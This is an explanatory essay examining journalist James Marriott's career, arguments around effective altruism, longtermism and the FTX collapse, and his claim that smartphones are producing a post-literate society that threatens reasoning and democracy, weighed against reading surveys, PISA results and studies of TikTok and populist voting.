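# James Marriott on effective altruism, reading and artificial intelligence

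## Marriott's career and his columns on effective altruism and longtermism

James Marriott is a British journalist who writes a weekly column on society, ideas and culture for The Times of London. His best-known argument is that smartphones are ending the age of mass reading. He first made it in *The dawn of the post-literate society* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Cultural Capital, and expanded it into a book, *The New Dark Ages* (2026).

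Marriott grew up in Newcastle upon Tyne and read English at Lincoln College, Oxford. He graduated "full of the idea of being a poet", he told Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, in *We're hurtling into a new era* (2026), but soon saw that poetry would not pay. He went to work for Bernard Quaritch Ltd, a London rare book dealer, where he specialised in seventeenth-century poetry, according to *James Marriott*, a note by the Swedish publisher Bokförlaget Stolpe. He wrote reviews for smaller outlets until the literary editor of The Times noticed him and hired him. He was an assistant on the books desk and, according to Cliveden Literary Festival's *James Marriott* (2023), deputy books editor before he became a columnist. He also reviews podcasts and, according to Penguin's *James Marriott*, presented *How Reading Made Us*, a Radio 4 series on the history of literacy.

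Marriott told Cherwell that columnists tend to overestimate how committed people are to ideas, since most people take up a belief because it raises their standing and helps them fit in. He gave progressivism as an example. No column by Marriott on effective altruism, longtermism or the book that made longtermism famous has been found, not even a headline, though effective altruism would seem an obvious subject for a writer with these interests.

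### Effective altruism and earning to give

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on ways to do the most good. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded it a little over a decade before 2022. Its first causes were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms, and the groups around it came to direct more than $400 million a year. Those figures come from *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy.

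The Church Times press column *The perils of reducing morality to a spreadsheet* (2022) points out that most charities already ask whether their spending helps anyone. Effective altruists also compare causes, then move their money or careers to whichever ranks highest. This implies, as The Critic's *The morality of altruism* (2024) summarises it, that the rest of us are probably giving too little or to the wrong people.

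The movement's most contested advice is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. McBain (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, gives the example of a student who could become a doctor or a banker. As a doctor in a poor country, he might perform ten life-saving operations a week, saving about 500 people a year. If he became a banker instead, he could pay ten such doctors, and his donations would save about 5,000 people a year if each doctor did as well as he would have.

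The sum is right, but the student can rely on it only if several other things are true. The ten doctors must be people who would not have found the same work without his money. He must go on giving once he is rich, among colleagues who don't. And the banking itself must do little harm, because the calculation leaves out any damage done in earning the money. MacAskill could at least claim to live by the advice about giving. In *Ineffective Altruism*, an Observer column that finds the idea morally shaky, Malik (2023) reports that MacAskill keeps £26,000 a year and donates the rest.

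### MacAskill's case for longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill made the case for it in *What We Owe the Future*. The book was out in the United States in August 2022 and was due in Britain on 1 September, according to Giving What We Can's *What We Owe The Future* (2022). The launch was very large for a work of moral philosophy. By 23 September, *What We Owe the Future updated media list* (2022), a tally by a sympathetic reader, listed 21 podcast appearances and 32 articles, none of which Marriott wrote.

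The argument rests on three premises, which Baggini, in *Save the Children’s Children*, calls boringly obvious on their face:

1. People who will live in the future count morally.
2. There could be very many of them.
3. What we do now can make their lives go better.

MacAskill's first premise is only that future people "matter significantly", a phrase Clover (2022) quotes from *What We Owe the Future*. This leaves room for giving them less weight than people alive today. MacAskill supports the second premise with the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years. If humanity lasts for even a fraction of that, billions of people are still to come.

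The third premise covers two different projects, which EA Forum's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes as the book divides them. One is to increase the quantity of future life by preventing permanent catastrophes such as extinction. The other is to make life better while civilisation lasts by changing its direction. On the second, MacAskill worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values, perhaps a bad one, becomes fixed for a very long time. One of his historical cases is the abolition of slavery. He thinks it could have gone otherwise, and concludes that moral change at the right moment can matter for centuries.

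The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. The people of the next town count, there are a lot of them, and I could improve their lives, but that doesn't make the next town a key moral priority of our time. The conclusion requires at least two further claims. The first is that we can foresee the effects of our actions far enough ahead, and that those effects last. The second is that money or effort spent on the distant future does about as much good as the best alternative use of it, even after we give people alive now whatever extra weight we owe them.

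Some invented figures show how much hangs on these additions. Suppose a sum of money would save 1,000 people from malaria for certain, and that the same sum spent on preventing pandemics would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. Suppose too that ten trillion people will live if we avoid extinction. The expected gain from the second option is

10,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10,000 lives,

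ten times the gain from the first. Count each future person at a tenth of a present one and the two options tie. Now suppose that the true reduction in risk is one in a hundred billion. At full weight the expected gain falls to 100 lives, and malaria wins by ten to one. Nobody knows how to measure the difference between one in a billion and one in a hundred billion, and the ranking turns on it. Stephen Bush of the Financial Times, whom Church Times quotes with approval, was pressing on this spot when he asked for more attention to "what we know works, rather than what we think might".

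The extinction half of the argument also needs the assumption that it is good to bring happy people into existence, which many philosophers reject. Without it, the 10,000 lives in the example do not count as a loss, because the people who would have lived them will never exist if the catastrophe happens. Church Times mocks the "perfectly imaginary billions of future lives". This is a weak objection to the first premise, because someone who buries poison that will kill villagers in two hundred years does wrong even though none of the villagers has been born. It is a stronger objection to the claim about extinction. The column notes that effective altruists also defend abortion on the ground that losing a potential life matters much less than losing an actual child. They can reply that a potential life still matters somewhat, and that ten trillion heavily discounted lives still add up to a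 large number. But then the conclusion depends on the size of the discount, which the three premises do not specify.

MacAskill's conclusion is easier to defend than it may look, because he calls the long-term future *a* key priority, not the most important one. Sigal Samuel made the same distinction in a Vox article summarised in the *What We Owe the Future updated media list*. She pictured longtermism as a train that stops at weak, strong and "galaxy-brain" versions, and advised getting off at the first. A weak longtermist needs to show only that some work on the distant future, at today's low levels of spending, compares well with other good causes. That seems defensible for work on pandemics, which also threaten people alive today, but it is much harder to show for projects whose whole benefit lies centuries away.

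### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, MacAskill's most famous recruit, went bankrupt two months after the book reached British shops. The two had met when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over a lunch near Harvard at which MacAskill urged him to earn to give, according to an account quoted in Church Times. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and promised to give his wealth away, as The Critic recounts; Forbes put that wealth at $24 billion in 2022. MacAskill advised FTX's Future Fund, which made grants to organisations he had ties to, according to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. In March 2022 MacAskill also texted Elon Musk about Bankman-Fried's interest in buying Twitter. *What We Owe the Past*, a critical essay in the journal Logos, opens with this episode. In November the price of a digital token that Bankman-Fried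 had created fell sharply. His roughly 130 linked companies depended on the token, and the business failed within a week. Police in the Bahamas had arrested him by 13 December, when Dunn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried exposes the moral conceit of effective altruism* that he would miss a hearing in Congress. A jury found him guilty of fraud and money laundering in early November 2023. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison, as Wenar (2024) notes in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*.

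MacAskill responded within days of the collapse in *A personal statement on FTX*. He recalled that people inside and outside the movement had warned that its ideas might be misused to cause harm. He had thought this speculative and unlikely, but now wrote that he "was probably wrong".

The fraud bears on earning to give, because Bankman-Fried's customers paid for his philanthropy and the doctor-and-banker comparison would have shown only the donations. It does not affect whether future people count or how many there may be. How far the philosophy was to blame is less clear. Dunn argues that it taught technology executives to rank people alive today below those of an imagined future. The Critic prefers an older explanation, that people can always persuade themselves that what suits them is also right. If that is correct, Bankman-Fried might have done the same under any creed that flattered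 him, although one that measures virtue by the size of the donation gives a man in his position an unusually good excuse.

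## The claim that people read less and think less well

Marriott posted *The dawn of the post-literate society* on 19 September 2025. It has since drawn about 22,000 likes, 1,300 comments and 6,700 reposts on his Substack newsletter. The Bodley Head published the book-length version, *The New Dark Ages*, in 2026. Rushton (2026), in *Reading James Marriott's The New Dark Ages*, counts 167 pages of text and estimates that a reader without a phone to hand could finish it in an afternoon.

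Marriott argues first that reading has collapsed across the rich world, and second that smartphones, which spread in the mid-2010s, caused this. Third, he argues that complex thought is decaying too, because it depends on reading and writing, and he takes falling test scores as a sign of this. Fourth, he argues that democracy is in danger because it needs citizens who can think in this way. He bases the last two claims on a theory of print from the scholars Walter Ong and Neil Postman. He bases the first two, and the claim about test scores, on publicly available surveys and test results.

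### What "post-literate" means

In a post-literate society, nearly everyone can still read a bus timetable, but books and other long texts no longer shape how most people think. This is a stronger claim than that people read fewer books, because people might read half as many books as their parents did and still be able to follow a difficult one. To show that a society is post-literate, Marriott needs evidence both that people spend less time on long texts and that they have become worse at understanding them.

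The critic Alan Jacobs, who blogs as ayjay (2025), dislikes the term because worldwide literacy is higher than ever. He would bet that the average person now reads and writes more words a day than in 1975. He may well be right, but Marriott is worried about longer reading, such as a book chapter, which requires a kind of attention that forty short messages don't.

In his UnHerd essay *The False Dawn of the Post-Literate Society*, the London writer Thomas Peermohamed Lambert (2026) agrees with much of this. He writes that people spend their days among forms, gas bills and office messages but have lost the habit of giving a text "sustained, immersive attention". He likens modern reading to the marks that ice-age hunters cut into bone and ivory, which stored information without recording speech. He is less gloomy about the future, because writing has drifted away from speech many times and poets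 such as Dante and Wordsworth have brought it back, so a new literary form may be coming. But these precedents concern how people wrote, and they give little reason to expect that people who have stopped reading will start again.

### How far reading has fallen

Marriott's most striking statistic is that reading for pleasure in America has fallen by forty per cent in twenty years. It matches the findings of Bone, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years*. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which people aged 15 and over account for everything they did in a single day. Their sample was 236,270 people, each interviewed once between 2003 and 2023, leaving out 2020. In 2004, the peak year, 28% of people had read for pleasure on the day in question. In 2023 only 16% had. The fall as a share of the starting figure is

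(28 − 16) / 28 = 0.43,

or 43%, which Marriott gives as forty.

The figure counts people who read for at least a minute on one particular day, rather than time spent reading. Reading time fell less because the remaining readers read for longer, an average of an hour and 37 minutes in 2023 compared with an hour and 23 minutes in 2003. Averaged over everyone, including non-readers, daily reading time fell 30%, from 23 minutes to 16.

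The figure also doesn't isolate books, because the survey puts novels, newspapers, magazines and audiobooks into one category. That category probably misses blogs and online news, so someone who switched from a printed newspaper to its website may appear to have stopped reading. The survey also records only a person's main activity, so listening to an audiobook in the car counts as driving. Until 2006 the category included reading scripture, which the survey then moved to religious activities, so the 2004 peak contains some reading that the 2023 figure leaves out. Bone and colleagues expect misclassification to have had minimal effects. That is probably right for a fall of this size, though these quirks all exaggerate it. The survey did not test reading ability.

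Surveys about books give a less dramatic picture. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 8,046 American adults in October 2025. According to surdeus's summary (2026), *Americans' Reading Habits Stable Since 2011*, 78% of women and 71% of men had read at least part of a book in the past year, and the overall share has barely moved since 2011. These results and the time-use results can both be true, because someone who reads one book a year counts as a reader in Pew's survey but is unlikely to be reading on the day the time-use survey covers. However, Bone and colleagues cite a series from the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency, in which the share of adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 49% in 2022.

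The essay's statement that "books are dying" is therefore too strong, at least for America. Marriott makes a better claim in his book, where he warns that knowledge is becoming confined to an elite minority. By 2023 Americans with postgraduate degrees were 2.79 times as likely to read on a given day as those who had stopped at high school, and Bone and colleagues found that the gap had widened.

Marriott writes that more than a third of British adults say they have given up reading. The figure comes from a survey of 2,003 adults by the Reading Agency, a charity. LoveReading's *The Reading Agency launches new research on the decline of adult reading* reports that 35% said they used to read for pleasure but had stopped. Some of them may have stopped decades ago, so this figure alone cannot show a recent collapse. Better evidence of a recent decline is that 50% said they read regularly, down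 from 58% in 2015. The charity's next survey, in 2025, put regular readers at 53%, according to The Bookseller's *Reading Agency founder urges the trade to reconsider what reading looks like*. A three-point rise is only just larger than chance would produce with samples of this size.

The steepest British fall is among children. Marriott cites the National Literacy Trust, another charity. Its 2025 survey drew 114,970 responses from people aged 5 to 18, according to ALIA Schools' *Children and young people's reading in 2025* (2026). Only 32.7% of those aged 8 to 18 said they enjoyed reading in their free time. That figure has since risen for the first time in five years. The National Literacy Trust's *Small uplift in children's reading for enjoyment* (2026), with 125,375 respondents, reports that 36.1% enjoyed reading and 20.3% read daily, compared with 58.6% and 32.0% in 2016. The rise coincided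 with a national reading campaign and recovered only a small part of the loss since 2016.

### Whether people think less well

Marriott says that the collapse of reading "is driving declines in various measures of cognitive ability". His main evidence is PISA, the test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The latest results, published a year after his essay, are worse than those available to him. The OECD (2026) tested 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in 2025 and recorded its lowest averages ever in reading and mathematics. Across its member countries, reading fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or about a year and a half of learning, and mathematics fell by 22. Schleicher (2026) reports in *PISA 2025* that science fell by only 7 points.

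The pattern of wrong answers gives Marriott some support, because it looks very like the loss of sustained attention that he describes. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, success rates fell fastest on questions about longer texts. Between 2018 and 2022, students held up best on questions that only asked them to find a single piece of information. The share who rushed through the opening questions and got them wrong rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025.

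But students also told the OECD that they were making less effort on the test, which carries no grade, so a wrong answer could reflect either poor concentration or a lack of effort. The OECD itself sees no "uniform erosion" of students' skills. Average science scores held steady between 2022 and 2025 while reading scores dropped by 14 points, and the top tenth of science students do as well as the top tenth did in 2006.

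The evidence on adults is weaker than Marriott suggests. He accurately quotes the headline of the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). The survey tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. It was carried out in 2022 and 2023, and the earlier round in 2012, according to *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 (PIAAC)* by Wheater, Kuhn and colleagues (2024). But "declining or stagnating" covers two different results. Within the European Union, literacy fell in seven countries and rose significantly in Finland and Denmark, according to the European Commission's *Survey finds adult skills have declined or stagnated* (2024), so in many others it did not clearly change. Gottlieb (2026) adds in *Zombie iPocalypse*, a review for Literary Review, that where scores fell, the least literate readers accounted for most of the drop.

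Finnish adults became better readers over roughly the same years in which the country's 15-year-olds lost 55 points in PISA reading. That is hard to reconcile with any theory that screens are making a whole society think less well.

Marriott also says that IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century but now seem to have begun to fall. He names no country, test or date. In the best-known case, among Norwegian conscripts, scores peaked with men born in the mid-1970s. They took the test about twenty years before smartphones became common, so smartphones can't have started that decline.

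His stronger evidence comes from Monitoring the Future, a long-running survey of American 18-year-olds. The share who report difficulty thinking, concentrating or learning new things was flat through the 1990s and 2000s, then rose from the mid-2010s. These are self-reports, not test results, and teenagers may have become more willing to report difficulty. Still, the survey fits his dates better than any other series he cites.

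### The students who could not read Bleak House

The essay cites a study in which American students of English literature "were unable to understand" the first paragraph of Dickens's *Bleak House*. Susan Carlson, Ananda Jayawardhana and Daniel Milne tested the students between January and April 2015 and published the study in 2024 as *They Don't Read Very Well*. Heidelblog's *The Literacy Crisis In America* (2025) prints extracts from it.

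The 85 students were English majors at two regional universities in Kansas. According to Wexler's *Struggles with 'Bleak House'*, each student sat with a facilitator for twenty minutes and worked through the novel's first seven paragraphs, reading a sentence or two aloud and then putting it into plain English. They could look up words on their phones. Of the 85, 49 understood so little that they could not have read the novel on their own, according to Fencing Bear at Prayer's *Reading Comprehension, Current Year A.F*. Another 32 followed some of the vocabulary and figures of speech but no more than half of the literal prose, and four were proficient.

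That is a dismal result for people who had chosen to study English, but it doesn't show a decline, because the researchers had no earlier group to compare them with. Marriott says that children once regularly read the book, and cites George Orwell's 1940 report that poor children aged 12 to 15 were choosing to read Dickens, but those children, unlike the students, did not have to explain the sentences to an examiner.

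The date is a second problem. By Marriott's account, smartphones became widespread in the mid-2010s, so most of these students had learned to read and finished much of their schooling before then. If their reading had got worse, something other than smartphones had probably started the decline. Wexler reasonably concludes that the trouble is not new. Marriott's book is more careful here than the essay. In the passage Gottlieb quotes, Marriott writes that "many struggled to understand" the paragraph.

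### Whether smartphones are the cause

The essay says of falling literacy that "what happened was the smartphone". Some of the timing fits. PISA reading scores peaked around 2012, and British children's enjoyment of reading fell by more than twenty points in the decade after 2016. The OECD also finds that students who use devices for leisure at school do much worse, but this may be because bored or struggling students are more likely to use their phones.

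The American reading figures fit poorly with the idea that smartphones caused the decline. Reading was already falling from 2004, three years before the first iPhone. Bone and colleagues found that a curved trend fitted the data no better than a constant decline of about 3% a year. If phones had transformed adults' habits in the mid-2010s, the rate of decline should have changed, unless the change was too small for the survey to pick up. The largest falls were among people over 65, who are not the heaviest users of TikTok. *Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada*, a review of national surveys, likewise found little change in reading time among Canadians under 50 between 1986 and 2015, and clear falls among older people.

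Differences between countries are also hard to explain by a single cause. Over the past decade, PISA reading scores fell by about 64 points in Iceland and 62 in the Netherlands, but by only 7 in Britain, the United States and Japan. In Taiwan they rose by 14. Teenagers in all these places have smartphones. Young adults in England improved significantly in literacy after 2012, though from a very low base, according to EDCentral's *Have England's youngest adults closed the international literacy and numeracy skills gap?* Marriott could reply that phones do harm everywhere and that good schools make up for it in some countries. That is possible, but schooling would then be a large part of the explanation.

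There is direct evidence that schools assign fewer whole books than they used to. An Amherst College teacher writing in Fortune (2026) cites a survey of 1,250 American high school English teachers, who assigned an average of 2.81 whole books in 2024–25, compared with four in a comparable survey from 2008–09. Marriott quotes The Atlantic's *The Elite College Students Who Can't Read Books* (2024), in which Nicholas Dames, a professor at Columbia, describes students overwhelmed by their reading. The article attributes much of the problem to schools that no longer assign whole books, and Dames admits he is tempted to doubt that the problem is new. Phones may still be an indirect cause, since teachers may have cut their lists because distracted pupils would not finish the books.

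The pandemic explains only part of the fall in reading scores, which began earlier. The OECD found no simple link between changes in scores and the length of school closures. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, but its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and saw no significant change. Pupils losing the habit of attending school may have mattered more than the closures.

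The OECD also concluded that migration and other changes in who sits the tests could not account for the overall decline in teenagers' PISA scores. Among adults, a growing share of foreign-born people explains part of the fall in scores in some countries. Gottlieb adds that changes in university admissions make it hard to compare students across generations, which weakens lecturers' despairing accounts of their students more than it weakens the PISA evidence.

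The OECD says the evidence "does not point to one simple explanation". It lists changed reading habits and heavier device use alongside absence, classroom disorder and weaker motivation. The press was less cautious. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026), a Reuters story, in its headline blamed a surge in screen time, then noted that the report had stopped short of endorsing smartphone bans.

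Gottlieb's main historical objection is that most of the decline in reading coincided with the rise of television. Marriott's book largely accepts this. According to Rushton, who taught in universities for over forty years and shares Marriott's sense that students read less well, the book dates the start of the decline to television and argues that the smartphone sped it up. Rushton is sympathetic but asks whether a recent decline has to continue to rock bottom. Gottlieb says more bluntly that things are "rarely quite as bad" as Marriott makes out. Marriott does not appear to have answered either review, or Lambert's essay, in print.

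The revised history fits the evidence better than the essay's version, but it attributes less of the decline in reading to smartphones. Gottlieb reports that Marriott has thrown his away. If all Americans did the same and every effect of the smartphone vanished, the country might return to the reading habits of 2004, when 72% of people read nothing for pleasure on an average day.

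## The claim that reason and democracy depend on reading

If reading were only a pleasant hobby, its decline would be sad but not dangerous. Marriott thinks it is dangerous, because he credits reading with much of modern science, rational debate and self-government. He builds the case from the work of six scholars:

1. People cannot work out long, abstract arguments without writing them down. Marriott takes this from Walter Ong's *Orality and Literacy* and from the classicist Eric Havelock, who argued that literacy set off the birth of philosophy in ancient Greece.
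2. Print brought this discipline into public debate, because following a written argument takes "considerable powers of classifying, inference-making and reasoning". The phrase is Neil Postman's, from 1985.
3. Printed textbooks let gifted students overtake their teachers, which helped to bring about the scientific revolution. This is Elizabeth Eisenstein's argument in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*.
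4. Cheap print turned the French public against the monarchy, as Robert Darnton describes in *The Revolutionary Temper*.
5. Old regimes fall when enough people can read. Orlando Figes noted that the English, French and Russian revolutions all came when literacy was approaching 50%.

Marriott concludes that a society that stops reading will lose what reading gave it. The premises vary a good deal in strength.

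### The eighteenth-century reading revolution

In the eighteenth century, reading spread through the European middle and lower classes, a change historians call the reading revolution. People who had read "intensively", rereading the same two or three books all their lives, began to read "extensively", taking in whatever newspapers, novels and histories they could find. One German clergyman thought these readers were more addicted than drinkers or smokers.

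Marriott measures the change by the number of books published in Britain. His Substack essay gives 6,000 for the first decade of the century and more than 56,000 for the last, a ninefold rise. A month later, in a version for The Free Press called *The Dawn of the Postliterate Society* (2025), he gave the first figure as 21,000. That makes the growth

56,000 / 21,000 = 2.7 times.

The higher starting figure is more plausible. According to Hodder Education's *The printing press*, England was already producing about 6,000 titles in the 1630s and 20,000 in the 1640s. The increase came from the arguments of the civil wars and the lapse of censorship, so political upheaval increased the supply of print as well as the other way round.

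Marriott also quotes the historian Simon Schama's remark that literacy in eighteenth-century France was "much higher" than in the late twentieth-century United States. On any ordinary meaning of literacy, this contradicts Figes, who puts French literacy below 50 percent at the revolution, since nearly every American adult in the 1990s could read a simple sentence.

A near-tripling over ninety years, in a country whose population was also growing, is less sudden than the reading revolution the essay describes, though none of this disproves that the revolution happened.

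### Oral and literate thinking

An oral culture keeps and passes on its knowledge by speech. Ong argued that such cultures put what they know into proverbs, stories and rhythmic verse because people forget whatever they don't repeat. Writing stores the words outside anyone's head, so an author can go back, find a contradiction and remove it. Marriott's example is the *Critique of Pure Reason*, a 900-page book that Kant reworked over many years and that nobody could compose aloud or follow by ear.

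Marriott also argues that a speaker in a TikTok video can persuade people by weeping, shouting or playing sad music, whereas an author has little to work with except the argument. He uses "print culture" to mean the habits of attention and argument that come from books, and thinks that as they fade we are returning to the mystical and quarrelsome style that Ong found in oral societies.

The point about Kant seems right. It is harder to show that the habit of reading improves how people think when they are not holding a book. Postman's main example is the series of debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas in 1858, in which one man spoke for an hour, the other replied for an hour and a half, and the first had another half-hour to answer. (Marriott calls them presidential candidates, but they were competing for a Senate seat.) Crowds stood outdoors to hear these speeches, and Postman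 argues that print had trained both the speakers and the audience. Rushton makes a similar case for the philosophers of 1920s Cambridge, whose conversation depended on having gone through each other's papers sentence by sentence. They may be right, but within three years of the Lincoln-Douglas debates this print-trained public was fighting a civil war, so its long attention span did not make its politics dispassionate.

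Gottlieb objects that Marriott overestimates the importance of printed books in particular. Aristotle's pupils in Athens and Aquinas's in thirteenth-century Paris had few books of any kind, yet they did a good deal of rigorous abstract thinking. This is a good objection to crediting printing with abstract thought, but a weaker one to Ong's argument, since Aristotle and Aquinas both wrote.

Psychologists have made a stronger case against Ong. He relied on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many who could not read declined to draw the conclusion, saying they had never been there. But the villagers who could read had usually also been to school or worked on a collective farm, so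 Luria could not tell whether reading, schooling or farm work had made the difference.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of reading from those of schooling in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981). They studied the Vai of Liberia, who learn their own script from friends and relatives, outside school. Vai readers who had never been to school did little better than non-readers on most tests of abstract reasoning. Their advantages were narrow, such as giving clearer instructions to someone who could not see what they were describing. Schooling made much more difference, especially to how well people explained their answers. The anthropologist Brian Street argued more generally in 1984 that the effects of literacy depend on what a society uses it for.

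Marriott could reasonably reply that he is defending long books, which the Liberian study did not test, since the Vai used their script mainly for letters and records. But he would then have to give up Ong's broad claim that writing itself transforms the mind, and it would still be unclear how much of the benefit comes from books and how much from years of being made to argue in a classroom.

*Is the decline of reading poisoning our politics* (2026) lists the media theorist Andrey Mir, the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, the historian Adam Garfinkle and the culture writer Katherine Dee as others who think digital life is returning us to oral habits. All four draw heavily on Ong, whom Marriott also relies on, so their agreement adds little independent support.

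In a footnote, Marriott denies that literate societies are "better" or more intelligent than oral ones, and he praises the memories of people in oral cultures. Belshaw goes further in *Literate communities have always looked different to their critics*, describing the songlines of Aboriginal Australians, which serve as maps, legal documents and histories, as a literacy equal to that of print. The two men disagree less than it appears, because Marriott claims that an advanced industrial society needs writing, and songlines are not evidence against that.

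### Printing, science and revolution

The mechanism behind Eisenstein's premise is clear. A student who owned an up-to-date mathematics text no longer had to rely on one master, and could notice where the master was wrong. Even a hostile critic, writing in Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble*, accepts that printing encouraged a certain kind of reasoning and that modern science and liberal democracy would not have arisen without widespread literacy.

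Darnton's account of France is also persuasive, within limits. Former political prisoners wrote bestselling memoirs about their unjust confinement. Pamphlets described the wealth of the aristocracy, and the public began to argue about state finances that ministers had previously discussed in private. Kings had ruled partly through parades, fireworks and equestrian portraits, but such spectacle works less well on people who have read about the state's finances.

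Figes's observation is the weakest of the five premises, at least as Marriott uses it. It covers three countries that had revolutions but leaves out those that reached the same level of literacy without one. Sweden and Prussia were among the most literate states in eighteenth-century Europe, and both remained monarchies. The three revolutions are also weak evidence that literacy leads to democracy, because each produced a dictatorship within about a dozen years, under Cromwell, Napoleon and the Bolsheviks.

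Marriott opens his essay by calling the reading revolution one in which "no monarch was beheaded". The Griffith Review critic replies that print led to plenty of bloodshed and quite a few beheadings. Marriott himself later says that print helped bring about revolutions that executed Charles I and Louis XVI. The critic adds that print made nationalism possible by letting strangers imagine themselves as one community, and that scientific racism, like Wittgenstein, is unthinkable without print.

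In *What did reading ever do for us?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Alastair Benn makes the related complaint that Marriott oversells the triumphs of mass literacy and says too little about its costs. His example is a dinner party in Proust, set in the 1880s, where the guests show off their newspapers and Pascal and misunderstand each other completely. These cultivated people were "ill-prepared for the age that followed", and their class largely did not survive it.

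Marriott concedes much of this. He writes that print "cannot abolish" partisanship and violence, and cites the aftermath of the French Revolution. He also admits that print carried fake news and conspiracy theories in the years before 1789, and that the Russian Revolution did not lead to peace or democracy. He goes further in *How Newspapers Helped Democratize Knowledge and Civic Participation* (2026), a Literary Hub extract from his book. He writes there that Germany was among the most literate nations on earth in 1900 and "descended into barbarism" in the 1930s, and that communications technology may not even be the most important influence on how people exercise power.

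These large concessions weaken his forecast more than his history. If print spread both the rights of man and race science, we can't tell from the history alone which the decline of print will harm more.

### Does democracy need readers?

Marriott makes three claims about democracy and sometimes moves between them without saying so. The weakest is that print helped to cause democracy. A stronger one is that print is "almost certainly a necessary pre-condition of democracy". The strongest is a prediction that democracy will fall as reading declines. He writes that the screen "is destroying the world of liberal democracy".

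The modest claim that reading helped democracy to grow is well supported. In the Literary Hub extract, Marriott points out that votes for all adults arrived alongside mass literacy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and that working-class movements used print to organise and to win pensions and the vote. It is hard to imagine the labour movement without pamphlets, though factories, trade unions and war also contributed to these changes.

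The bolder claim, that democracy needs print, doesn't follow from the modest one, because print could have helped democracy arise without being needed to sustain it. The usual counterexamples, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, don't refute the bolder claim either. Both had print without democracy, but Marriott never said that print was enough. Only a democracy without print, or without many readers, could prove him wrong.

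India became a democracy when most of its people could not read. It held its first general election between October 1951 and February 1952, and the 1951 census had put literacy at about 18% (27% among men and 9% among women). Each candidate had a separate ballot box marked with a symbol, so voters did not need to read a name. The system survived Indira Gandhi's suspension of civil liberties in 1975, and two years later an electorate in which most people still could not read voted her out.

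Marriott's best defence is that he said "print", not "mass literacy". India in 1951 had newspapers, a long written constitution and a governing class of lawyers and authors, and people who could not read could hear the news from people who could. India therefore fits the claim. But if a reading minority was enough to sustain democracy among 360 million people, one might be enough in Britain or America too, and the confinement of knowledge to an elite, which Marriott fears, would be unfair but would not end democracy. He could say instead that India's democracy became more secure as literacy rose, but that supports only the modest claim that print strengthens democracy.

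In the book he seems to have moved some way towards this. In the Literary Hub extract he says only that print "tends to help" make societies more democratic, overall and in the long term. That is much easier to defend than the essay's "necessary pre-condition", although Gottlieb quotes him as writing that the foundations of liberal democracy "are crumbling".

The prediction also requires a level of reading below which democracy fails, and evidence that we are approaching it. Gottlieb asks how much reading, by whom and of what kind, would prevent a collapse, and Marriott has no answer. Gottlieb also cites surveys from the 1990s in which 72% of Swedes, but only 15% of the Portuguese, reported reading any book at home over the previous twelve months. He warns that such polls are unreliable, but even a rough gap of that kind is a problem for the prediction, because Portugal was a stable democracy.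 It had become one in the 1970s, as had Spain and Greece, and much of Eastern Europe followed after 1989. If the decline of reading began with television, as Marriott's book says, democracy made some of its greatest gains during that decline.

Marriott describes how the damage might happen. In Rushton's summary of the book, false claims are easy to make but hard to refute, because refuting them takes logic and evidence, so demagogues gain when the public loses patience with long explanations. Voters choose a tribe first and then adopt its whole list of opinions. This is plausible, though the book dates the habit of choosing a tribe first to the 1960s. Print has also always carried nonsense, such as the supermarket tabloid reports Gottlieb recalls of Elvis's antics on the moon.

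### TikTok and votes for populist parties

Marriott's only statistical evidence about politics is the essay's claim that "TikTok usage correlates with increased vote share for populist parties and the far right." He names no study there, but several researchers have looked for this correlation and have generally found it. It is much less clear whether TikTok causes the votes.

*The TikTok factor* (Tukiainen, Lahdelma and colleagues, 2024) used an online survey conducted in Finland in March 2023, just before a parliamentary election. Among 1,069 people aged 15 to 29, TikTok users were about ten percentage points more likely than non-users to support the populist Finns Party. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for sex, education, political outlook and distrust of politicians. Right-wing respondents were no more likely than others to use the app, which makes it less likely that TikTok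 attracts people who already lean right. But the survey took place only once, so it could not show whether TikTok use came before support for the party, and the researchers say that the support may have led to the use.

In *TikTok use and young AfD voters*, Gattermann and Tulin (2025) surveyed the same 999 people in Germany in three waves around the European election of June 2024. Among the 855 who voted, each extra day a week on TikTok was associated with a three-percentage-point rise in the likelihood of voting for the far-right AfD. Someone who used it every day was 21 points more likely to vote for the party than someone who never did. Gattermann and Tulin then compared each person's answers across the waves, which removes the effect of anything fixed about that person, such as upbringing. The link shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

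That result does not rule out an effect from TikTok. The three waves covered only about six weeks, and around 80% of people did not change how often they used the app from one wave to the next, so there was little change in use to analyse. Heyna (2024), in *Can TikTok Drive Support for Populist Radical Right Parties?*, does find a causal effect in another German survey. He matched users with similar non-users, and also used an instrumental variable, a factor that should influence votes only by changing how much people use TikTok. By his estimate, TikTok raised support for the AfD but did not bring users closer to its views on immigration. This suggests that the app makes a party more appealing without changing what people believe, though the finding depends on the instrument being valid.

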